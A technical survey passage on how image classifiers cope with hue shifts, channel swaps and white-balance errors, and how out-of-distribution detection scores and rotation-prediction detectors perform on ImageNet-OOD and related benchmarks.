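Lengyel and colleagues compared colour augmentation, which randomly changes the colours of the training pictures, with networks designed to handle hue shifts. Each cell of the table shows accuracy on the original pictures, followed by average accuracy across hue shifts.

| Network | Flowers | Cars | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 / 13.4% | 76.5 / 55.6% | 93.7 / 85.3% | 69.7 / 54.7% |
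| Ordinary, colour augmentation | 68.8 / 68.4% | 80.6 / 80.7% | 93.0 / 92.9% | 69.4 / 67.1% |
| Colour-equivariant early layers | 68.4 / 33.3% | 77.1 / 68.2% | 93.9 / 91.4% | 70.0 / 62.3% |
| Colour-equivariant early layers, colour augmentation | 71.7 / 71.4% | 80.3 / 80.3% | 93.9 / 93.8% | 69.4 / 68.7% |

Augmentation removed nearly all the accuracy loss from hue shifts. It lowered accuracy on normal pictures by 0.3 points for ImageNet and 0.7 for CIFAR-10, but raised it for flowers and cars. The flower and car collections are small, so the extra variety may have helped more than the loss of colour information hurt.

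Stronger augmentation can cause a larger drop in accuracy on normal pictures. Hosseini and Poovendran trained VGG16 with the full range of hue and saturation shifts. Accuracy under their search for colour shifts that fool the model rose from 5.7% to 69.1%, but accuracy on normal pictures fell from 93.6% to 89.9%.

### Greyscale and edge detection

Converting every picture to greyscale removes hue altogether, but the network must be trained to handle greyscale input. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, gave greyscale pictures to a ResNet-34 trained on colour, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. They then trained a second ResNet-34 on colour pictures while also training it to match the outputs of a network that received only greyscale versions. It scored 69.5% in greyscale, about 7 points higher than the first network, with no loss of accuracy in colour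 (74.6%).

Greyscale input is a poor choice if colour defines the class. Lengyel and colleagues made an artificial task with 30 classes, each a combination of a digit and one of three colours. A greyscale network scored 24%, while an ordinary one scored 72%. Converting an image to greyscale also doesn't fully cancel a hue shift or undo a channel swap. The 120° hue shift, for example, changes the reddish pixel's grey value from 100 to 136. A greyscale network can still fail on negatives too, as in the road-sign example.

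Le and Kayal designed edge-detection units that tolerate negatives. For each channel c, the unit takes a small patch p_c, subtracts the patch's mean, applies a filter w that all channels share, and drops the sign of the result:

output = Σ α_c × |w · (p_c − mean of p_c)| + b.

The network learns α_c and b. In a negative, every pixel value x becomes 1 − x and the mean m becomes 1 − m, so x − m becomes m − x. Only the sign changes, which doesn't affect the unit's output. The researchers used these units as the first layer of a VGG network for CIFAR-10 and of a ResNet for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

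| Network | Normal | Negative | Colour-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10, edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, colour augmentation | 82.3% | 51.3% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 81.1% | 81.1% | 80.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ordinary | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, colour augmentation | 48.6% | 19.7% | 46.7% |
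| Tiny ImageNet, both | 42.3% | 41.6% | 41.2% |

Augmentation with colour shifts barely improved accuracy on negatives in Tiny ImageNet, so it is not a reliable defence for an engineer who expects them. Using both remedies lowered accuracy on normal pictures by less than 2 points on CIFAR-10 but by 10 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is a large loss for a service that rarely receives a negative.

### Colour-equivariant networks

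A colour-equivariant network keeps the colour information but applies each filter in several hues. With three hues, it makes two extra copies of each first-layer filter, moving the weights for red, green and blue along by one more place each time. If a filter detects a red petal, its copies detect the same petal in green and in blue. A hue shift of 120° moves the three responses along by one place, as a quarter turn moves the responses in a rotation-equivariant network. Later layers can still use the order of the responses to tell the colours apart.

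In the task with coloured digits, the equivariant network scored 91%, compared with 72% for the ordinary network. The training set had few examples of some combinations of digit and colour, but the equivariant network could apply what it had learned about a red 4 to a green one.

The three copies match hue shifts of 120° and 240° exactly, so accuracy on flowers peaked there and dipped in between. On normal ImageNet pictures, a fully equivariant network lost 2.9 points, but Lengyel and colleagues gained 0.3 by making only the first two of the network's four stages equivariant. At equal width, a layer with three hues and 3 by 3 filters takes about four times as many multiplications as an ordinary layer. The usual preprocessing also has to change, because separate means and standard deviations for red, green and blue would break the symmetry between the channels.

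*Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the idea to saturation. Its networks made fewer errors under colour shifts than Lengyel and colleagues' networks on all six image collections tested.

### White-balance errors

Cameras correct for the colour of the light (white balance), and a wrong setting gives the whole picture a blue or orange cast. These errors are more common in real photographs than large hue shifts. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated white-balance errors on ImageNet with five light colours and two camera styles. Six networks each lost 10 to 11 points of accuracy.

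A more realistic test used 518 unprocessed camera pictures of CIFAR-10's classes, developed with right and wrong settings. These results are from AlexNet, an early convolutional network.

| Training pictures | Right white balance | Wrong | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| With random hue, saturation and value | 79.0% | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| With simulated white-balance errors | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

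Correcting the picture before classification recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy without retraining. Training on simulated errors recovered more, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10's own test pictures by 0.7 points and on CIFAR-100's by 3.3 points. Ordinary hue and saturation changes lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.6 points.

After setting the white balance, a camera changes the colours again in ways that depend on their brightness, so multiplying each channel by a fixed factor, as FoCal does, can't undo a white-balance error. Afifi and Brown found such simple corrections inadequate for finished pictures and used a method that also includes squares and products of the channels.

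### Colour sensitivity in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests show that classifiers are still sensitive to colour, and training for other kinds of robustness doesn't necessarily reduce this. Kihara and colleagues compared nine versions of ResNet-34 on ImageNet. Averaged over ten hue settings, including the original colours, the ordinary version scored 61.8%. A version trained on pictures with artificial textures relied more on shape but scored only 62.3%, and one trained to resist small pixel changes scored 50.6%, down from 66.0% on normal pictures.

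The researchers' own version learned partly from a network trained on recordings from an event camera, which registers only changes in brightness. It averaged 65.4% accuracy across the hues but lost 4.2 percentage points on normal pictures. With a stronger training recipe for both networks, its advantage on shifted hues shrank to 1.8 points and its loss on normal pictures grew to 5.1.

Models trained on pictures and text also rely on colour. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP on 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable. Accuracy fell from 81.0% on standard pictures to 51.3% on pictures in unusual colours, and CLIP tended to mistake a yellow aubergine for a lemon. The unusual pictures came from a web search and included drawings, so colour may not explain the whole loss. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) predicted an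 object's typical colour from the internal features of five image encoders more accurately than always guessing the most common colour would, even when the picture was grey.

In *ColorBench*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 32 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. They shifted the hue of the whole picture or of one area by 90°, 180° or 270° and asked questions whose answers didn't depend on colour. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine altered versions. GPT-4o scored 46.2%, or 69.9% when prompted to reason step by step. The best model, InternVL2.5-78B, scored 86.2%.

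This is a strict measure. A model that was right 95% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would score only 60%. The score also counts questions the model gets wrong in the original colours, so it mixes sensitivity to colour with general ability. The models tested are now several generations old.

### What a check before the model can see

A check on colour averages can in principle detect a swap of red and blue, the fault that lowered the scores of Qiu and colleagues' phone models by 7 to 19 points. In the ImageNet means used for normalisation, red is 0.079 higher than blue, and a swap reverses this difference.

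Suppose that the amount by which red exceeds blue varies from picture to picture with a standard deviation of 0.15. A check that reports a swap whenever blue exceeds red would then be wrong for about 30% of pictures. Averaged over 100 unrelated pictures, the difference has a standard deviation of only 0.015, so the normal and swapped averages are more than ten standard deviations apart. The pictures must resemble the service's usual traffic, because a batch of seascapes would also be blue. If only one uploader's software swaps the channels, the average over all uploads will hardly change.

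There seems to be no published experiment that measures how well such raw colour averages detect a swap. The closest test uses the classifier's answers. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, recorded the probability a classifier gives to its top class while the service is working properly, and compared later batches with this record. Their test raises an alarm if the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about

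√(−0.5 × ln(α/2) / m),

where m is the number of pictures in the batch and α the accepted rate of false alarms. With α at 1%, the limit is 0.16 for 100 pictures and 0.05 for 1,000. Batches of moderate size were enough to detect a swap of red and blue. But the test runs after the model, and an alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could equally be rotated pictures or new subjects.

A check on a single picture has to use its content. *Chanel-Orderer* (2024) describes a network that uses what it has learned about the usual colours of objects to predict which of the six possible channel orders a picture has. Blue skin or purple grass strongly suggests that the channels have been swapped. A blue-tinted picture of a plain wall gives no such clue, and a blue tint may be genuine in pictures taken at dusk or under water. Nearly grey pictures also give few clues. Negatives are easier to recognise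 when all the pictures share a layout, as chest X-rays do.

A service that rejected every picture with an odd tint would also reject genuine photographs, including many that the classifier would label correctly. Sun and Lampert note that software generally can't identify the suspicious pictures in a batch with certainty, so their method shows an operator a small sample in which unusual pictures are likely to be more common than in the full batch.

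## What out-of-distribution scores react to: the ImageNet-OOD experiments

A batch test can show an operator that a service's pictures have changed, but rejecting individual pictures requires an OOD score for each one. Most of these scores use a trained classifier's outputs or internal features, so an engineer can add one without retraining. Yang and colleagues built the ImageNet-OOD dataset to find out whether such scores respond to unknown objects or to pictures that merely look unusual.

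### Six common scores

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class that the classifier chooses:

S(x) = max over k of p_k.

The maximum logit is the largest raw number, max over k of z_k. The energy combines all the logits:

E(x) = −ln(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

A normal picture should have low energy, so detectors use −E(x) as the score. The table gives all three values for three pictures of dogs, using a classifier with the classes dog, seal and cat.

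| Logits (dog, seal, cat) | Answer | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 1 | dog | 0.98 | 6 | −6.02 |
| 3, 2.5, 1 | dog | 0.57 | 3 | −3.55 |
| 1, 6, 2 | seal | 0.98 | 6 | −6.02 |

With a threshold of 0.8 for the probability or −5 for the energy, a detector accepts the first picture and rejects the second, although the second label is correct. It also accepts the third, which the classifier has confidently mislabelled "seal". None of these scores depends on which class has the largest logit, so the detector can't distinguish a confident mistake from an equally confident correct answer.

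The maximum logit and the energy depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Logits of 4 and 1 give the same top probability as logits of −4 and −7, but the energies are −4.05 and 3.95. A detector based on energy can therefore reject an image of an aeroplane if all its logits are low.

Other scores use the features in the network's last internal layer. The Mahalanobis distance compares a picture's features h with the average features μ_c of each class c in the training set:

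S(x) = −min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within the classes. Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which training pictures vary little. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, a difference of 2 in the first adds 1 to the distance, while the same difference in the second adds 16.

The nearest-neighbour score needs no class averages. It is the negative distance from h to the k-th closest training picture:

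S(x) = −‖h − h_(k)‖.

This requires the detector to store features of training pictures. With ResNet-50, the features of all 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures take up about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per value, but an operator can store features for only a sample of the pictures.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. It finds the main directions in which the training features vary. For a new image, it measures how much of the feature vector lies outside those directions and rescales this amount into an extra logit for "none of the classes". It then compares that logit with the energy of the ordinary logits.

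### Unknown classes in familiar photographs

A fair test of these scores needs photographs that show unknown objects but otherwise resemble the training set. ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes are a subset of the larger ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were collected in the same way. Yang and colleagues took their unknown classes from the rest of ImageNet-21K.

Many of those classes aren't really unknown. "Frozen dessert" includes ice cream, which is one of the 1,000 classes, and nearly every picture labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is another. The researchers removed all classes broader or narrower than a known one. They also removed everything under "organism", because labels such as "herbivore" and "cattle" overlap but aren't linked in the hierarchy. They then spent 20 hours choosing visually distinct classes by hand and 6 hours removing mislabelled pictures. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807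 pictures in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors. Since it has no classes of animals or plants, it can't show how well a score rejects unfamiliar species.

The researchers used three existing collections to represent known classes in an unfamiliar form. ImageNet-C contains photographs altered with blur, noise, contrast changes and similar corruptions. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of all 1,000 classes. None includes systematic rotations or channel swaps, so the results apply only indirectly to sideways or miscoloured photographs.

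The researchers tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks: the six above, Max-Cosine, ReAct and ASH. Max-Cosine uses the angle between the features and each class's weights. Before computing the energy, ReAct caps unusually large feature values, and ASH removes most of the smaller ones. The table gives the average AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet pictures from pictures of unknown classes. OpenImage-O is an older test set drawn from a different photograph collection.

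| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6% | 79.8% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.0% | 64.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% |

ASH beats the maximum softmax probability by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses this lead on ImageNet-OOD, where even the best alternative, Max-Cosine, beats the maximum softmax probability by only 0.9 points. When the researchers looked at the pictures on which the scores disagreed most, they found that ViM tended to reject pictures that resemble textures, and ASH those that resemble text. Part of the two methods' success on OpenImage-O may therefore come from the style of its pictures, which would not help a service whose unknown objects appear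 in ordinary photographs.

### Known classes in an unfamiliar style

New-class detection requires a detector to accept a sketch of a dog and reject a photograph of a capacitor. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the ordinary ImageNet pictures with one of the three altered collections and kept ImageNet-OOD as the set to reject. The last column of the table uses the same pictures as the first, but shows how well each score separates the classifier's correct answers from its wrong ones.

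| Score | New classes, ImageNet-C | New classes, ImageNet-R | New classes, sketches | Failures, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% | 80.8% |
| Maximum logit | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% | 76.9% |
| Energy | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% | 75.5% |
| ViM | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% | 70.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 57.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% | 51.9% |

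None of the nine scores exceeded 55.5% for new classes with ImageNet-C, and all fell below chance with the renditions and sketches. The nearest-neighbour score ranked a sketch of a known class as more normal than a photograph of an unknown class in only 26% of pairs. In these tests, an unfamiliar style lowered the scores more than an unfamiliar object did.

To check whether the renditions were simply less like ImageNet than the unknown objects were, the researchers used a separate network, trained on other photographs, to measure how far each picture was from its closest match in ImageNet. They then compared groups of renditions and unknown objects at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily. For energy, lines fitted to the results gave an AUROC at zero distance of 85% to 87% for renditions and 76% to 78% for unknown objects. The maximum softmax probability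 showed no clear difference.

The researchers also tested the scores on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks had not learned any classes, so a sound score should not distinguish between sets of pictures, and its AUROC should be about 50%. This was the case for ImageNet-OOD. But the scores tended to rate blurred pictures as abnormal, and noisy pictures and renditions as more normal than the original ImageNet photographs, probably because even random filters respond differently to smooth and grainy pictures. In a trained network, too, some of what a score measures may be unrelated to the classes the network has learned.

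### Correct answers that detectors discard

On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit is 0.7 points better than the maximum softmax probability at detecting new classes, but 2.8 points worse at detecting failures. The difference comes from known pictures that the classifier gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy, the AUROC for new classes splits into two parts:

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs unknown) + (1 − a) × AUROC(wrong vs unknown).

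| Score | Correct vs unknown | Wrong vs unknown | Correct vs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 54.7% | 86.4% |
| Maximum logit | 86.3% | 61.8% | 77.7% |
| Energy | 85.4% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

For a classifier with 77% accuracy, the maximum logit loses about 0.5 points on correctly classified pictures and gains about 1.6 on misclassified ones. It improves the total by giving misclassified pictures higher scores, which helps new-class detection but harms failure detection.

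In an appendix, Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD, then counted how many correctly classified pictures it also rejected.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Maximum logit | 17.8% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| ReAct | 27.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% |
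| ViM | 22.2% | 85.3% | 68.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 59.0% | 91.7% | 80.2% |

ViM discards about 4 points more correct answers than the maximum softmax probability on ordinary pictures, and 32 points more on corrupted ones. Adding ViM with such a threshold could therefore remove most of the benefit of training a classifier to cope with poor photographs. The maximum softmax probability is the safest choice in this comparison, though it still discards more than half of the correct answers on corrupted pictures.

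### Three rules for shifted pictures

Researchers have proposed different rules for pictures of known objects that look unusual. Generalized ODIN, a method from 2020, treated all such pictures as ones to reject. In 2023, Jingkang Yang, Zhou and Liu argued that a detector should accept them all, an approach they called full-spectrum detection, because classifiers are meant to generalise to new pictures of known things. Their score, SEM, combines a part that reflects both the subject and the style of a picture with a part that reflects only the style, so that the style largely cancels out.

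In the same year, Averly and Chao proposed a model-specific rule: a detector should reject whatever the particular classifier gets wrong, a task known as failure detection. Yang and colleagues list Averly and Chao's study among four that found no benefit from newer scores for failure detection.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 sideways photographs of known objects and labels 600 correctly. Under the 2020 rule, a perfect detector rejects all 1,000 and discards 600 correct labels. Under the full-spectrum rule, it accepts all 1,000, including the 400 with wrong labels. Under the model-specific rule, it rejects only the 400 with wrong labels.

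The model-specific rule seems best for the users of this service, but it makes detectors harder to compare because the pictures to reject change with the classifier. The full-spectrum rule keeps the right answers the same for every classifier, and any improvement on the 400 has to come from a better classifier. The 2020 rule is useful if the pictures are sideways because the software ignores Exif tags. An engineer then needs to know about all 1,000, since the same fault turned the correctly labelled ones sideways too.

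OpenOOD v1.5, a widely used benchmark for detectors, includes a full-spectrum test. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found this test much harder than the ordinary one on ImageNet. Averaged over five sets of unknown objects, the AUROC for energy fell from 84.0% in the ordinary test to 66.7% in the full-spectrum test. A version of ASH that also rescales the remaining features fell from 89.7% to 76.3%, but was still the best score tested. This ranking doesn't contradict the failure results above, because the full-spectrum test doesn't count rejecting a known object that the classifier has mislabelled as a success.

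### The argument that the scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot solve the problem, because neither logits nor feature distances measure whether a picture comes from a different source or shows a new class. Logits measure how uncertain a classifier is about which known class to choose, and feature distances measure whether a picture's features are unusual.

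In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had reached 95% accuracy without learning to separate cats from dogs, so the features of the two animals largely overlapped. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished the dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

To estimate how much of the error is unavoidable, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ImageNet pictures from those of unknown objects. Unlike a real detector, this "oracle" had examples of both. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of 100%. The researchers call this shortfall irreducible, but a more flexible classifier might separate some of the remaining pictures.

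Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to the feature directions most useful for a given set of unknown objects raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals, so an engineer can't choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of inputs will arrive.

Scores based on logits have a different weakness. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. The AUROC for separating these normal photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about striped textures as about normal photographs, so the scores separated the two no better than chance.

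The researchers also tested several popular remedies. Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on a set of unrelated pictures. It improved detection of most kinds of unknown object, but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known objects that looked different. This is a serious drawback for a classifier trained to tolerate rotation or recolouring. Bayesian methods represent uncertainty about the network's weights. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, so more training data made detection worse in a test with three classes.

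Generative models learn p(x), how likely each picture is among the training data. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a picture comes from elsewhere depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), so p(x) alone doesn't determine it. The paper illustrates this with single numbers instead of pictures. Normal and abnormal values follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the normal values assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, although −2 is almost certainly normal, and its AUROC is about 86%. A model centred far to the left describes the normal values very badly, but it reaches 92% because it gives lower numbers a higher likelihood than higher ones.

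Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes usually improves detection. They recommend building classifiers that can handle mild changes in appearance rather than detecting those changes.

### Replies and evidence since 2025

There seems to be no published point-by-point reply to this argument, but later experiments bear on parts of it. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, found that known and unknown pictures often do separate along one direction in a network's features, even when both are blurred or noisy. Their method, DART, looks for this direction while the service is running. It keeps one average feature vector for pictures that seem known and another for those that seem unknown, starting from the maximum softmax probability and updating both with each batch. A picture at distance d_in from the first average and d_out from the second gets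 the score

1 − d_in / (d_in + d_out).

A picture at distances of 2 and 6 scores 0.75, which marks it as probably known. The full method averages these scores over several layers. On ImageNet, DART reached an average AUROC of 96.1%, against 86.9% for the maximum softmax probability.

This shows that the features can contain the necessary information. It also supports Li and colleagues on one point, because DART finds the direction from the unknown pictures themselves. DART works best when those pictures have something in common. In the main tests, half of each batch consisted of unknown pictures from a single collection. When the researchers mixed all five collections, the AUROC fell to 68.1%. They consider such mixtures rare in practice, but a service that accepts uploads from anyone might well receive them.

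In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on small and medium-sized image datasets to see whether one can predict which scores will suit a given network. Scores based on probabilities were best at catching misclassified images of known classes. For unknown objects, the best score depended on the network and on how much the objects differed from the known classes. On convolutional networks, energy and the maximum logit did well when the objects resembled the known classes, while scores based on the layout of the features became more competitive when the objects were very different. On vision transformers, most of the best scores measured the error in reconstructing an image's features from the main feature directions.

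The researchers then used eight measurements of how tightly and evenly a network's features cluster by class to predict a shortlist of scores. They fitted the predictor on one convolutional design and applied it to another without using any unknown pictures. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best score on the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available score by 55% to 80%. But the engineer still has to pick one of about eight scores on the list. On ImageNet models and vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

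Training methods also affect detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the original version's 76.2%, then declined slightly. They link the decline to training methods such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend pictures or paste parts of one into another. These methods compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so known and unknown pictures overlap more. The newer PyTorch recipe for ResNet-50 had the same effect. An engineer who replaces the old weights with the new ones will probably gain accuracy, but needs to set the detector's threshold again and may need a different score.

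Changing the network design can have a much larger effect, as Guglielmo and Masana found on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC over five sets of unknown objects.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.0% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
| ReAct | 87.2% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH with rescaling | 89.7% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| Ranked activation shift | 86.6% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

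ASH fails on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and vision transformers, because some of their features are negative. ASH keeps the largest features and multiplies them by exp(r), where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of those it keeps. In ResNet-50 no feature is negative, so if the features are 4, 3, 1 and 0 and ASH keeps the top two, r is 8/7 and the factor is 3.1. In the newer designs, the features might be 4, 3, −4 and −5. Then r is −2/7 and the factor is 0.75, so ASH shrinks the features that it should strengthen.

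Ranked activation shift, the researchers' own method, avoids this ratio. It replaces a picture's largest feature value with the average largest value in the training set, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Pictures then differ only in how their features are ranked. The method has no settings to tune and adds 6% to the running time of an energy detector.

### How small and large changes move the scores

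In the ostrich example from Yang and colleagues, the original photograph scored higher than 99% of ImageNet-OOD pictures on energy, ViM and ReAct. After the researchers zoomed in, the classifier still gave the right answer with a probability of 98%, higher than for 95% of the ImageNet-OOD pictures. But the ostrich now scored higher than only 84% of them on energy, and about 61% on ViM and ReAct. This is a single picture chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often zooming has this effect.

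To measure how strong changes affect whole collections of pictures, Lee and colleagues applied 15 corruptions at the highest severity, including noise, blur and simulated weather, to known and unknown pictures. The classifier was RegNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet.

| Score | AUROC, clean pictures | AUROC, corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 86.9% | 72.8% |
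| Maximum logit | 86.4% | 75.7% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.6% | 26.3% |
| ViM | 87.6% | 30.3% |
| DART | 96.1% | 89.1% |

ViM was slightly better than the three logit scores on clean pictures and far worse than chance on corrupted ones. The three scores that fell below 50% all compare a picture with stored information about clean training pictures, which no longer matches what the network produces when the picture is corrupted. The effect depends on the classifier and the data. With CIFAR-100 and a different network, the same three scores stayed between 59% and 65% on corrupted pictures, close to the 62% for maximum softmax probability.

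AdaSCALE, which Guglielmo and Masana compare with their own method, deliberately alters each picture slightly and measures how much its strongest features change. They change more for unknown objects than for known ones. On ConvNeXt-B, AdaSCALE reached an AUROC of about 86%, compared with 65% for SCALE, the method it extends. It is slower than scores that need only the classifier's normal run, because it needs an extra backward pass for every picture.

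None of these experiments let an attacker choose how to change the images. Gradient attacks on the maximum softmax probability, the maximum logit or the energy could search for small pixel changes that push an unknown image's score past the threshold. An operator who expects deliberate attacks should therefore test the detector and the classifier together.

A quarter turn moves every pixel and a channel swap recolours most of them, so a detector's response to zoom or added noise is a poor guide to its response to either change. An engineer can measure the effect by applying both changes to validation pictures and counting how many correctly labelled ones the detector still accepts. Researchers have run related rotation tests on detectors that learn to predict how far a picture has been turned.

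## Detectors that learn to predict rotation

The scores in the ImageNet-OOD experiments come from classifiers that learned only to name objects. A network can also learn which way up its training pictures normally are. If it misjudges the orientation of a new picture, the picture may show something unfamiliar. *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations* (Golan and El-Yaniv, 2018) trained a network on pictures of a single class, such as dogs, to tell dozens of geometric transformations apart, and used its answers to detect pictures of anything else.

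### A second output for quarter turns

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, gave an ordinary classifier a second output, which estimates whether the picture has been turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. Both outputs use the same internal features. The rotation output needs no extra labels, because the program turns the training pictures itself. For a picture x with label y, the network minimises

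−ln p(y | x) + Σ_r −ln q(r | R_r(x)),

where p is the class probability, q the rotation probability, and R_r(x) the picture turned by r. Only the rotation output trains on turned copies.

At test time, the program shows the network all four turns of a new picture and averages the rotation losses:

L_rot = ¼ × Σ_r −ln q(r | R_r(x)).

Suppose a dog image is shown in four rotations, and the network gives the correct rotation probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95. The average loss is 0.08. For an unknown object, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, the average loss is 1.11. A network that gave every rotation a probability of 0.25 would have a loss of ln 4, or 1.39.

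The detector combines this loss with the classifier's confidence, which it measures by how far the class probabilities are from uniform:

KL[U‖p] = −ln K − (1/K) × Σ_k ln p_k.

With three classes, KL[U‖p] is 1.98 for probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.01 for probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The paper's formula adds this term to the rotation loss, but high confidence, which makes the term large, suggests a normal picture, while a high rotation loss suggests an abnormal one. The term must be subtracted for a higher score to mean "more abnormal", which gives L_rot − KL[U‖p]. The dog then scores −1.90 and the unknown object 1.10.

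### Results on CIFAR-10 and single classes

Hendrycks and colleagues trained the network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on eight kinds of abnormal picture, three of which were artificial patterns. The table gives the AUROC for each of the other five and the average for all eight.

| Abnormal pictures | Maximum softmax probability | With rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% |
| House numbers | 91.9% | 98.9% |
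| Scenes from Places365 | 87.7% | 92.2% |
| Scenes from LSUN | 88.5% | 93.2% |
| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% |
| Average of all eight | 91.4% | 96.2% |

The gain is largest for textures, which often have no clear top. It is much smaller for CIFAR-100, probably because many of its objects have an obvious upright position even though their classes are unknown. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) held out one dog breed at a time as the unknown class and found that rotation prediction helped with some breeds and hurt with others. An unfamiliar breed stands the same way up as a familiar one, so its orientation is little help in detecting it.

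Hendrycks and colleagues also trained detectors on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as abnormal. These networks predicted rotation together with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 8 pixels, which makes 36 combinations.

| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Deep InfoMax, which learns features that preserve information about the picture | 57.9% |
| One-class support vector machine on raw pixels | 58.8% |
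| Deep SVDD, a neural network for modelling one class | 64.8% |
| Invariant Information Clustering, which groups pictures without labels | 67.4% |
| Method of Golan and El-Yaniv | 82.3% |
| Rotation prediction alone | 83.3% |
| Supervised network with examples of other objects | 87.3% |
| Rotation and shifts | 90.1% |
| Rotation and shifts, with examples of other objects | 95.6% |

The rotation-and-shift detector reached 96.9% for cars but only 77.5% for aeroplanes, which can point in many directions in a photograph. On 30 ImageNet classes, predicting rotation alone averaged 65.3%. Adding shifts, resizing and a mechanism for comparing distant parts of the picture raised the average to 85.7%. The supervised network averaged 56.1%.

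### How much the test-time turns contribute

Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021), in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task*, trained a similar CIFAR-10 network but ignored its rotation output at test time and used only the maximum softmax probability. The AUROC on the same eight kinds of abnormal picture still rose from 90.7% to 96.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training, so an operator may get it without running the network four times per picture.

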